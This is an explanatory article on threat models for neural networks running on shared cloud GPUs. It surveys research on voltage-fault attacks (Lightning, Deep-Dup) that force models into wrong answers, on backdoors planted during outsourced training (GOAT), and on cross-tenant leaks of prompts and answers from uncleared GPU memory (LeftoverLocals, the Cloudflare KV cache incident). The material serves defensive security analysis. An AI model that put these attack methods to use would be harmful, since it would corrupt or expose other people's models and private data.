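# Threat models for neural networks on rented GPUs: cloud operators and malicious tenants

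## Who shares a GPU cloud, and what there is to steal

A GPU cloud rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large neural networks run. Most companies that build or adapt a neural network don't own enough of these chips, so they run it on somebody else's machines, sometimes alongside other customers' programs. A threat model is a written statement of whom such a company distrusts, what it wants to protect from them, and what it chooses to trust without proof.

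The research focuses mostly on two adversaries. The operator is the cloud vendor that owns or runs the machines, including all its staff. A malicious tenant is a customer who rents capacity on machines that others may also use. The operator already has administrator access to the system beneath the customer's software, while a tenant has to find a way past the isolation between customers.

### The parties and the machine

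A hypothetical firm sells hospitals a tool for drafting discharge letters. It fine-tuned (trained further) an openly published language model with 70 billion parameters on several hundred thousand patient records. It rents eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each to run the fine-tuned model for forty hospitals.

The firm is both the model owner and a tenant, and its network is the guest model on the operator's hardware. Its users are the doctors who type in case notes. The patients described in those notes have the most to lose and no contract with anyone in the cloud. The other tenants could be rivals, students or someone using a stolen credit card. Everyone depends on the chip maker, usually NVIDIA, which writes the GPU's firmware and driver.

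The server is a stack of layers, and whoever controls one layer can usually interfere with those above it. At the bottom are the GPU chip and its memory. The chip is started by firmware, small programs stored in the hardware. A GPU server also contains other processors that run their own software. The baseboard management controller lets staff restart or reinstall the machine remotely, and a data processing unit often handles the network traffic. *Workload Isolation*, NVIDIA's guide for GPU cloud operators, calls for checking the start-up software on both of these processors and on the main processor.

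The operator's software runs above the firmware, and together with the physical server it makes up the host. The main part of this software is the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for its cloud partners gives the open-source program KVM as an example. A virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, which in turn runs containers, packaged programs that share the operating system's kernel (its core). A container escape occurs when code inside a container gains control outside it. The inference server is the top layer, and it takes in prompts, runs the model and sends back answers.

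Customers can rent GPUs at different levels of service. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* lists bare machines and virtual machines first, then managed containers, then a complete AI platform. The operator runs more of the stack at each successive level.

A GPU reads and writes the server's main memory directly, without passing each request through the central processor (CPU), and a tenant's program influences which addresses the GPU requests. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which host memory a device such as a GPU may reach. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes how this works on machines that let the GPU keep a small cache of address translations. If the GPU doesn't find a translation in its cache, it sends a request to the IOMMU, which looks up the physical address in the host's page tables and returns it. The GPU caches the result and afterwards goes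 straight to memory. Because the host's software fills in the tables, the IOMMU protects the host from a tenant's GPU but doesn't protect the tenant from the operator.

### Five ways to share

In the simplest arrangement, called "bare metal", a tenant rents a whole server and installs its own operating system. NVIDIA rates this as the best isolation a tenant can get, with no neighbours and much less access for the operator, but also as the most expensive option. Different customers still use the same machine one after another. NVIDIA tells operators that at each handover they must wipe memory, erase the local drives and return all firmware to a known good state.

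Virtual machines are cheaper, and NVIDIA expects them to suit most customers. Each one can have exclusive use of its GPUs while it runs. If the hospital firm's eight GPUs fill a server, it has no neighbours there either. If it had rented only two, other tenants might be using the other six. They would share no GPU, but all of them would depend on the same hypervisor, main memory and network hardware. NVIDIA's *Terms and Definitions* uses the term "concurrent multi-tenancy" for several tenants active on one physical host. In its guide for operators, the company calls this arrangement "inherently less secure" and recommends one tenant per server where possible.

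An operator can also divide a single GPU into partitions. NVIDIA's feature for this, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each partition its own processors and, according to NVIDIA, its own path through the memory system, including cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) models a provider that rents parts of a GPU to outside customers, who run containers on them. A small partition of an 80 GB GPU has 10 GB of memory.

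How well such partitions keep tenants apart depends on the software and hardware around them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues examined the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a GPU to an Arm CPU. Its tenants use their partitions from containers that all share one GPU driver. NVIDIA's stronger alternative, a virtual GPU with a separate driver for each tenant, does not run on Arm machines. The researchers also found that the partitions share a limited pool of hardware counters, which record how often the GPU accesses each region of main memory so that the driver can move busy regions closer. When a program in one partition used up the pool, a program in another partition lost its count. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but does not consider it a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that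 their method does not need a shared connection.

Time slicing is cheaper still, but it isolates tenants much less. Several tenants take turns on one GPU, and software does all the switching. NVIDIA, in *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, states that the sharers have no memory isolation and no fault isolation, so one job's crash can bring down the others. (Kubernetes is the standard program for managing containers across many servers.) AWS gives its cloud customers much the same warning in *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*. Both documents describe jobs within one cluster, which may all belong to one company. NVIDIA's guide for operators assigns every virtual machine to exactly one tenant, so an operator who follows it will not put two customers in the same virtual machine. For virtual machines that take turns on a GPU, NVIDIA offers virtual GPUs that divide the chip into partitions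 and then share each partition in time, and it recommends them for hosting several tenants' models.

In the last arrangement the customers bring no code at all. They send prompts to one inference server, which works on many requests at once. For each request the server keeps a KV cache, GPU memory that holds a language model's intermediate results for a prompt so that the model need not compute them again for every new word. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, note that this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests, and that a long session can take up tens of gigabytes. The arithmetic is short. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the network stores one list of numbers called a key and another called a value. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and each list holds 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes. Then one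 token needs

2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

and a patient file of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB. Often only the server program's own bookkeeping separates one customer's cache from the next. Noor and colleagues count the leakage of prompts between tenants among the dangers of sharing caches. The hospital firm runs a server of this sort itself, so to its forty hospitals it is the operator.

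Operators accept weaker separation because sharing GPUs saves money. An idle GPU costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, and Noor and colleagues report that a GPU serving one program often runs out of memory while its processors sit idle, or has spare memory while its processors are fully used.

### What there is to lose

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of the computing time, data and methods that make a model expensive to develop. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A rival would have to pay for all of this again to reproduce a model, but a thief with the weights needs only machines to run them on and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

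RAND considers size an advantage for the defender, since the largest models fill terabytes and copying that much data is easier to spot. The hospital firm has less of this advantage because its model has 70 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second carries in about 19 minutes. If the firm limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 31 hours, and somebody has a fair chance of noticing. The limit doesn't stop the operator, who can copy the memory or the disk directly from the host.

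Side channels leak information indirectly, through timing, power use or contention for shared hardware, and some are far slower than any network. At 10,000 bits per second, a side channel would take three and a half years to leak the firm's weights but only a couple of seconds to leak a page of text. The weights are therefore mainly at risk from someone who can read memory or storage directly, while slow side channels threaten smaller secrets.

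One target is the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of a network's layers. RAND points out that it is much easier to carry off than the weights, even in an engineer's head, and that many more employees need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the value of the two. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen design or training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The hospital firm's architecture has no value as a secret because the firm started from a public model. The value of its weights lies in what the tuning added. The weights may also contain patient details, since language models can memorise passages of their training data.

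Losing the patient records is worse than losing the model, because the firm can train a new model but cannot make a leaked medical history private again. The same is true of prompts and answers. They are short and recent, and they pass through the machine in readable form thousands of times a day. Whoever controls the inference server sees all of them, and anyone who reads the KV cache may see them too.

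An adversary can also do damage without stealing anything. If someone alters the weights or interferes with the calculation while it runs, the tool may write the wrong dose into a letter. Nothing would crash, and the doctor might not notice. In *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Huq, Lin and colleagues list flawed decisions and loss of trust among the main effects of attacks on GPUs.

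The remaining concern is availability, or whether the service runs. Huq and colleagues rate attacks that overload a service as common and easy to launch. They also name cryptocurrency mining as by far the most common motive for hijacking cloud GPUs. These ratings are a vendor's judgement, without incident counts to support them, but the point about mining suggests that many intruders want the chips and have no interest in the model.

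### What a threat model states

A usable threat model specifies the assets, the adversary's position and powers, what the defender trusts, and which dangers are out of scope. What the defender trusts is called the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. A part is "trusted" if the promise depends on it, even if that part is unreliable. For the hospital firm in an ordinary virtual machine, the base includes the chip, all the firmware, the hypervisor, the drivers and every employee of the operator with administrator access.

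Three studies from 2020 protect or attack neural networks on shared hardware, and they draw these lines in very different places.

*SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, whose defences a customer can switch on or off according to three parameters of the threat model. The first is how tenants share the chip. In temporal sharing, one tenant at a time has the whole accelerator. Others can observe a job only from outside the chip while it runs, but may look for leftover data afterwards. In spatial sharing, jobs from tenants who don't trust each other run on the chip together, and can also observe or obstruct one another through its queues, buffers and arithmetic units. The second parameter is whether the model is secret, and the third is whether the user's input is.

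Which threats matter depends on what is secret. Traffic between chip and memory rises and falls as the network moves from layer to layer, so an observer can work out the layers' sizes. This matters if the model is secret, because an attacker who knows its structure can then craft inputs that help recover the weights. Banerjee and colleagues exclude this threat when the model is public and only the input is secret. Defences slowed their prototype by about 4% to 35%, depending on which were turned on.

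They distrust both the other tenants and the operator. Their trusted computing base still contains the manufacturer, a protected area on the CPU, and the compiler and driver that run inside it. The customer checks the platform through attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about its identity and software. They don't cover physical tampering with memory, leaks through heat or radio emissions, or attempts to stop the service. The hospital firm, whose tuned weights are private although its base model is public, would set both secrecy parameters to "yes".

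*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the operator is trusted and the attacker is another tenant on the same chip. The asset at risk is the correctness of the victim model's answers. The chip is an FPGA, whose circuits a customer can rewire, and all its tenants share one power supply. The malicious tenant suddenly draws a great deal of power, which causes errors in the victim's weights as they travel from memory to the chip. In the stricter version of the threat model, the attacker has only some test data and the victim model's answers, and cannot see its weights or design. Even so, 20 errors among 23 million packets of weights were enough to make an image classifier get every picture of an ostrich wrong. The threat model's weak point is its realism, since the paper acknowledges that clouds did not yet let several customers use one FPGA at the same time. GPU partitions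 do allow simultaneous use, though a GPU tenant cannot rewire circuits.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) assumes an adversary at the other extreme, one who controls all the host's software, its main memory and the GPU. The only trusted component is the CPU package, whose protected area the host cannot read or change. The asset is the integrity of training, and the goal is to prove that nobody planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one on ordinary tests, so those tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

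Training entirely inside the CPU's protected area would be too slow, so GOAT has the untrusted GPU do the training and the CPU repeat a random sample of the steps. The CPU also caps how far any single step can move the weights, so an attacker has to corrupt many steps. If the CPU checks each step with probability *p*, an attacker who corrupts *k* steps goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it checks 5% of steps and the attacker corrupts 135, that probability is less than one in a thousand. GOAT reports training 2 to 20 times faster than inside the protected area alone.

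GOAT distrusts nearly everything, but it does not keep the training data secret. The GPU receives the data in readable form because the scheme is meant for public data, such as pictures of traffic signs. If it were used on hospital records, it would prove that the operator had not altered the training, but the operator could still read every file.

An adversary's position can also change during an attack. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) assume a hostile hypervisor, either because the vendor is dishonest or because a guest has broken in through a flaw in the cloud's software.

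### What an attacker can spend

Adversaries who start from the same position can differ in skill, money and patience, which are usually measured with the five "operational capacity" categories in RAND's 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026, while the list of attack methods grew from 38 to 44.

| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting advantages |
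|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, insider | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Far smaller | Significant access, such as a senior researcher's |
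| OC4, leading cyber institution | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, including legal cover |
| OC5, top state priority | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

RAND deliberately combines resources and access into one scale. The two rows for OC3, a gang with a million dollars and an angry employee, share a category because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. This is a sensible shortcut for a company that secures its own offices, but in a rented cloud it obscures the main decision, which is what access to assume an attacker has. Renting a virtual machine costs little, so an OC1 amateur can start as a neighbour. A technician at the cloud operator has no more money than the amateur but starts below the hypervisor. The technician isn't an insider in RAND's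 sense because they work for a supplier, and RAND lists vendors with access to information among supply-chain attacks.

The hospital firm's threat model should therefore list an attacker's position and resources separately. The firm might decide to defend against any tenant up to OC3 and against one dishonest employee of the operator, and to leave out OC5 as beyond its means. It should also consider which country the servers are in. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure against intelligence services using state power on their own soil, where they can order the operator to cooperate. Renting the whole server keeps other tenants off the firm's GPUs, but the operator keeps most of its access unless the hardware itself can keep the machine's owner out.

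## The 2021 Lightning study: a host that controls the GPU's power

Even if hardware kept the operator out of a customer's memory, the operator would still decide when each job runs and how much power the chip gets. In *Lightning*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues found that controlling both was enough to make a customer's model give wrong answers, at least for small image classifiers on gaming cards. A revised version appeared in 2023 in a peer-reviewed journal on chip design.

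### Two routes to the same position

*Lightning* assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor. This attacker is either a dishonest vendor or a guest of an honest vendor who has exploited a flaw to gain the hypervisor's privileges. Sun and colleagues treat the two as a single adversary because the attack requires only control of the host.

This describes the attack accurately, since a command to lower the GPU's voltage has the same effect whether the vendor or the guest sends it. But it leaves out differences that matter for defence. A patch to the hypervisor may stop the guest, but not the vendor. The guest must also finish before anyone notices the break-in, while the vendor controls the logs and can take months.

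Earlier researchers distinguished attacks by outsiders from attacks by the cloud operator's staff. *CloudVisor* (2011), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes three places to attack the software that manages virtual machines. Two are open to outsiders. The third is the operator's maintenance tools, which staff can use to copy a virtual machine's memory or clone the whole machine. Zhang and colleagues judge attacks by staff to be much more powerful and easier to carry out.

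An outsider could also plausibly have taken control of the host through a flaw in its hypervisor. Zhang and colleagues counted 35 vulnerabilities reported in VMware's software by the end of 2010, and 32 in Xen, another widely used hypervisor. Szefer and Lee, in *Architectural Support for Hypervisor-Secure Virtualization* (2012), searched the US national vulnerability database in the summer of 2011 and found 78 for VMware's ESX and 98 for Xen. Neither count separates flaws that would give a guest control of the host from less serious ones.

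### Four designs that keep the hypervisor out of memory

On an ordinary server, an attacker with the hypervisor's privileges can read or change a guest's memory, so they have little reason to manipulate voltages. *Lightning* therefore starts from research that tried to remove this access.

CloudVisor is a small monitor that runs underneath the hypervisor, in the processor's most privileged mode. It tracks which virtual machine owns each page of memory. If the hypervisor maps a guest's page for itself, the monitor first encrypts the contents so the hypervisor can't read them. It also encrypts the guest's virtual disk and checks the data for tampering when the guest reads it back. The monitor has about 5,500 lines of code. Without it, a customer would have to trust Xen and its management software, which had almost 8.5 million lines. Programs that used the disk or network heavily ran 4.5% to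 54.5% slower, and others slowed by at most 16.8%.

Szefer and Lee moved memory protection into the hardware. Their design, HyperWall, stores tables of access rights in a reserved part of main memory that no software can access. When the hypervisor or a device tries to use a page, the hardware checks the tables and can deny access. The hypervisor can still start, pause and stop virtual machines and move memory between them.

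Neither design protects data inside a GPU. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) addressed that by changing the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the driver. Normally the driver can write the GPU's page tables directly, so whoever controls the driver can map a victim's data into another program. Under Graviton the driver has to go through the command processor, which records who owns each piece of memory and blocks such a mapping. The customer's program encrypts its data and commands before sending them to the GPU. The researchers emulated the new hardware on NVIDIA cards and measured a slowdown of 17% to 33%.

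In *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (2019), Jang, Tang and colleagues propose HIX, which changes the CPU's side and leaves the GPU as it is. HIX moves the important parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system into a protected area on the CPU, and gives that area sole control of the GPU. Further changes stop the operating system from rerouting the connection afterwards. HIX reduced speed by 26% on average, a figure that also comes from emulation.

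All four protect stored data and data in transit, but they give much less assurance that the arithmetic is correct. Zhang and colleagues state that CloudVisor cannot guarantee "execution correctness". They don't think this matters much, because customers would easily notice wrong results and leave. That is reasonable for a web server, but a neural network also makes mistakes of its own, so a doctor who finds a wrong dose in a discharge letter would probably blame the hospital firm's model rather than the cloud operator.

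Szefer and Lee assume that the hardware works correctly. Volos and colleagues have a broader goal, which is for computation on the GPU to proceed "without interference from the adversary", but they also assume that nobody can corrupt data within the GPU's package. They argue that it is hard to open the package and get at the connections inside, but an attacker who changes the voltage doesn't have to open it.

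Sun and colleagues assume that the host cannot read or write the guest's memory but still schedules the jobs and sets the GPU's voltage and frequency. They also assume that the chip has no hidden backdoor but can fail when someone runs it outside its limits.

These assumptions fit HIX poorly. If only the protected driver can write to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings, the host can't change the power in the usual way. An attacker would need another path, perhaps through the card's voltage regulator. The assumptions are more plausible for other designs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of attempts to isolate GPU programs from the host, finds that many prototypes leave the part of the driver that sets voltage and frequency outside the trusted computing base.

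### How a mismatch of voltage and frequency flips bits

A GPU lowers its voltage and clock frequency when its workload is light and raises them under load. This technique, called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, saves a lot of energy. It is safe as long as the voltage is high enough for the frequency.

The reason lies in how a chip keeps time. At each tick of the clock, registers pass their bits into a web of transistors, and the results must reach the next registers before the following tick. They must also arrive slightly early and hold still, for a period called the set-up time. The circuit works if

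signal delay + set-up time ≤ length of one clock cycle.

Lowering the voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, which lengthens the delay, and raising the frequency shortens the cycle. Suppose a chip runs at 1 gigahertz, so each cycle lasts 1 nanosecond. Its slowest path takes 0.85 nanoseconds and its registers need 0.05, which leaves 0.1 to spare. If a drop in voltage stretches the path to 1 nanosecond, the total becomes 1.05 and the register may store the wrong bit. Raising the clock to 1.25 gigahertz at the original voltage can cause the same error, because the cycle then lasts only 0.8 nanoseconds and the circuit still needs 0.9. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) likewise attributes voltage and clock faults to missed set-up times.

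The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of 0.75 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

The attacker needs only software, since the host can change the GPU's voltage and frequency through NVIDIA's driver. According to the 2024 survey, Sabbagh and colleagues had already made a GPU miscalculate this way in an attack they called "overdrive". They had also used a more precise version to cause errors in an image classifier.

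Such faults are transient. The chip works normally again once the voltage returns to normal, and the weights in memory are unchanged, whereas a Rowhammer attack changes the stored bits. If the hospital firm compared its model file with a clean copy after a voltage attack, the two would match.

### Finding the computations that matter

GPU errors do not necessarily make a neural network fail. When Sun and colleagues caused faults at random, their networks' accuracy fell by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

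*Neighbors From Hell* (2020), an experiment on an FPGA, found even less effect. The researchers placed a power-hungry circuit next to a network that was classifying photographs, much as a malicious tenant would. At the network's safe clock speed, the strongest circuit they built did not reduce the network's accuracy. They could run the network at 1.18 to 1.31 times that speed without losing accuracy.

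Networks tolerate random errors because a classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. If "cat" scores 9 and "dog" scores 4, an error changes the answer to "dog" only if it raises that score by more than 5 relative to "cat". Most errors have a smaller effect, because each score depends on thousands of intermediate results and the later layers absorb small disturbances.

A few well-placed errors are another matter, as the 20 corrupted packets in Rakin and colleagues' *Deep-Dup* showed. *Lightning* uses gradients to find the right places. A gradient measures how strongly the final result depends on one number inside the network. Let *L* be the loss, a score for how wrong the answer is, and let *h* be one intermediate result. A small error *e* in *h* changes the loss by roughly

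Δ*L* ≈ (∂*L*/∂*h*) × *e*.

If the gradient ∂*L*/∂*h* is 0.001 at one point and 2 at another, the same small error raises the loss about two thousand times as much at the second point. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while the attacker uses them to look for the computations where a fault would raise it most. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker can instead use the gradient of the desired label's score.

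The formula holds only for small errors, and a flipped exponent bit causes a large one. The attacker also doesn't control the error's size or direction. A high gradient therefore indicates a promising target, but the attack may still fail.

The attacker must also aim the fault. A network computes its layers in order, so the timing of the fault largely determines which layer it affects. The size and duration of the voltage drop affect how many circuits fail. In the journal version, Sun and colleagues choose these settings with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the most effective ones and varies them for the next round. Such a search suits the problem because, according to the 2023 study of clock frequency, it is generally hard to establish why a particular fault succeeded.

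### What the experiments found

The team attacked four small image networks on three consumer GeForce cards. In the 2021 version, targeted faults lowered accuracy by an average of 64.5 percentage points and a maximum of 78.3. A classifier that starts at 90% and loses 78.3 points ends at 11.7%, close to the accuracy of guessing among ten labels. The journal version reports a larger average loss, 69.1%.

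The attempts to force a chosen wrong label are more worrying, because people would notice a service that suddenly got most answers wrong. These attempts succeeded 67.9% of the time on LeNet-5, whereas random mistakes among the ten digits would have produced the chosen label about 11% of the time. However, LeNet-5 is a 1990s network for reading handwritten digits, with about 60,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the hospital firm's model.

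The test machine was also very different from a secure cloud. The paper describes the guests as virtual machines, but they were containers on a Windows computer. A container normally relies on the host's GPU driver, so the host controls the power settings. If the hospital firm rents virtual machines, the operator would usually assign each GPU to one of them, and the driver would run inside that guest. The host would then have less direct access to the power settings.

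The experiment also didn't test any of the four secure designs. HyperWall, Graviton and HIX need hardware changes that ordinary machines don't have. The experiment is good evidence that someone with a GPU's power controls can corrupt a network's answers. The argument that the attack would get past memory isolation is untested, but it is fairly strong where the host keeps those controls, because the attacker never has to read or write the victim's memory.

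### How much the attacker has to know

A weakness in the argument is that the threat model denies the attacker access to the victim's weights and structure, yet the search for sensitive computations takes the victim's network as its input. The search uses gradients, which can't be calculated without the network. An attacker who can't access the guest's memory must therefore get a copy of the network some other way.

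Many companies run openly published models unchanged, so an operator can easily rehearse the attack by downloading the same files and running them on an identical card. Rehearsing an attack on the hospital firm is harder because its fine-tuned weights are secret. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so many of the sensitive computations may be the same as in the public base model. This is a guess, and the tests on four small networks don't show whether it is correct.

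An attacker may also be able to do without the gradients. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) made an image network output wrong labels of their choice with a single disturbance of the clock. They targeted the last step, where the chip picks the label with the highest score. Every classifier of this kind ends with that step, whatever its weights, so the attacker knows in advance what to target. However, the network ran on an FPGA, where a fixed circuit does each job at a predictable time. The right moment is harder to find on a GPU, because thousands of small tasks share the processors.

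A timing side channel can help the host find it. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticised earlier proposals for isolating GPUs because they ignore side channels. They showed that an attacker could tell what kind of picture a network was classifying just by timing the routines on the GPU. A host that can time routines that precisely also has a good idea of when each layer runs, which is part of what a fault attack needs. Volos and colleagues and Jang and colleagues had both excluded side channels from their threat models.

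This attack is easier for an operator than for a tenant who has just broken into the hypervisor. An operator may have a legitimate copy of the model, for instance because it offers the same one in its own catalogue, and it can practise on spare cards from the same batch. The tenant has to find the victim, work out which model it runs and experiment on a live service, where every failed attempt risks a crash.

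### Data-centre GPUs and possible defences

Gaming cards are designed to be adjustable because many buyers like to run them faster than the maker recommends. It is less clear whether the attack would work on the cards used in clouds. The 2024 survey called the effect of voltage and frequency changes on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, "uncertain". NVIDIA's published description of the card gave little detail about power management. The survey also considers an attacker with physical access to the server who sends false commands to the card's voltage regulator, which researchers have done with CPUs.

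Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that host administrators can freely read and change an H100's control registers in its normal mode. They also report that the card's confidential mode hides nearly all of these registers but leaves open a few whose functions NVIDIA has not documented.

Large language models give an attacker many chances to spoil a discharge letter, because a letter of several hundred words takes several hundred passes through the network and an error in one word can affect every word after it. Changing one dose and leaving the rest readable is harder. The attacker would have to cause a fault while the model is generating the right word, on the right one of several GPUs, without seeing the text.

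The most direct defence is to take the controls away from the host. Intel did this after attackers used voltage changes against SGX, the protected area on its CPUs. According to the 2024 survey, Intel added a setting that disables the software interface for overclocking and included the setting's state in the CPU's attestation, so a customer can check that the interface is off before sending secrets. The survey suggests a similar approach for GPUs, along with sensors that detect unusual voltages or clock signals. Without these controls, the operator would lose some ability to save energy, and the sensors would help only if the host could not switch them off.

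A customer can also repeat the work and compare the answers, though running everything twice doubles the bill. If the host attacks every run and each attack succeeds with probability 67.9%, the rate *Lightning* reports for LeNet-5, it gets the same false label twice in 0.679² ≈ 46% of cases and three times in a row in about 31%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. They may not be, because some pictures are probably easier to push towards a certain label than others, and repeating the work would then catch fewer attacks.

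Checking a random sample of the GPU's work takes less computation than checking all of it. In Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' GOAT, for example, a CPU repeats some of the GPU's training steps. This works well against a host that must corrupt many steps to succeed. A single altered prescription would usually go undetected, since a 5% sample misses any one answer 95% of the time. The check also depends on the CPU computing correctly, and on a machine without Intel's fix, the host may be able to lower the CPU's voltage too.

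## Memory that is not cleared between customers

The attacker in *Lightning* controls the host, but even a tenant with no special privileges can sometimes read another customer's data from memory that nobody has wiped since that customer used it. This happened in a laboratory attack called LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, and by accident in Cloudflare's AI service in late summer 2026.

### Why software overwrites memory instead of wiping it

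When software finishes with a piece of memory, it usually marks it as free without wiping it, so the old contents stay there until something writes over them. Wiping would be wasted work for correct programs, which always write to memory before reading it. But a hostile program can read the old contents on purpose, and a buggy one can read them by accident.

On ordinary computers, the operating system fills a page of main memory with zeros before giving it to a different program, so the new program can't read the old one's data. This doesn't protect customers who share an inference server. The operating system and the GPU driver treat the server as one program reusing its own memory, so they don't wipe a page when it passes from one customer to another.

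Memory pages are often reassigned because GPU memory is scarce. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* (2026) describes serving large models as a fight for it. The hospital firm's eight GPUs have 640 GB in total, and the model's weights take up 140 GB. The remaining 500 GB can hold the KV caches of about 15 patient files of 100,000 tokens each, so the cache for another file must reuse memory that held an earlier one.

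Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that inference servers commonly overwrite cache pages without wiping them because this is faster. A rough calculation suggests that it saves little time. One of those patient files takes up about 33 GB, or 4.1 GB on each of the eight GPUs. If each GPU can read or write 2 terabytes per second, wiping the file takes about 2 milliseconds. Generating a single token takes nearly 9 milliseconds, because each GPU has to read its 17.5 GB share of the weights. The server would also have to make sure that each wipe finishes before it reuses the page, which is harder with several machines. Even so, wiping is probably practical for a firm that handles medical records.

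### LeftoverLocals: reading what the last program left

A GPU's processors work in groups, and each group has a small amount of very fast memory on the chip, usually called local memory (NVIDIA calls it shared memory). Programs use it for data they need repeatedly, because fetching that data from the GPU's main memory is much slower. Neural networks use it heavily to multiply large matrices. The GPU copies a small block of each matrix into local memory, multiplies the blocks and moves on to the next pair.

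*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the American security company Trail of Bits, reported that some GPUs let one program read what another had left in local memory. The attacker writes a GPU program that reserves some local memory and, without writing anything to it, copies its contents to a place the attacker can read. Such a program typically needs no special privileges and, according to a company statement quoted by SecurityWeek, can be shorter than ten lines.

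The researchers used this method to obtain a language model's responses to another user. The model ran on llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, and the attack worked even when the attacker and victim were in separate containers.

Local memory is tiny compared with a language model, but the attacker needs very little of the data that passes through it. To choose the next token, a model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, then multiplies it by the weights of its last layer to give every possible token a score. A list of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 KB, so a GPU with 64 groups of processors and 64 KB of local memory in each could hold 256 such lists in that memory. Anyone who recovers the list and knows the last layer's weights can repeat the multiplication and find the token.

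The recovered text can contain mistakes. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports that the listener extracted "Facebook" where the model had written a similar name, such as Google or Amazon. A slightly damaged list would produce such mistakes, since related words tend to have similar weights in the last layer. These mistakes give the victim little protection, because someone listening to discharge letters might get the name of a drug wrong and still learn the diagnosis.

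The attack is easiest on an openly published model because anyone can download its last layer. Against the hospital firm, the last layer of the public base model would probably be enough.

Trail of Bits names four makers of affected GPUs: Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says the tests did not find the problem on NVIDIA devices. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024), the paper version of the disclosure, refers to earlier findings of leaks on NVIDIA's GPUs, so the company may have dealt with the problem before these tests.

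This limits the danger in rented data centres, where most GPUs come from NVIDIA. Of the four affected makers, three mainly supply phones, tablets and personal computers, while AMD also sells data-centre GPUs. Sorensen still believes the flaw may affect machine-learning software in data centres as well as in small devices. The attacker also has to run code on the victim's GPU at nearly the same time as the victim. Time slicing between customers would allow this, but giving each tenant whole GPUs would not.

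Some makers issued updates, and CERT/CC's notice refers readers to statements from Apple, AMD and Google. SC Media reported that many affected devices had no patch when Trail of Bits published its findings. Without an update, according to TechRepublic, programmers would have to change every GPU routine that uses local memory so that it clears the memory itself. They would then have to check that the compiler, which translates their code for the chip, had kept the clearing instructions. Compilers routinely delete instructions that don't affect a program's result, and clearing memory that the program will never read again doesn't affect it. Having the maker's driver or firmware clear local memory whenever the GPU switches from one customer's program to another's is more practical.

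### Cloudflare: other customers' text in ordinary answers

Workers AI is a Cloudflare service that runs models for customers, who only send prompts. On 27 August 2026 it began offering GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Until 9 September, some customers who sent very long prompts got answers containing material from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source inference engine Cloudflare was using.

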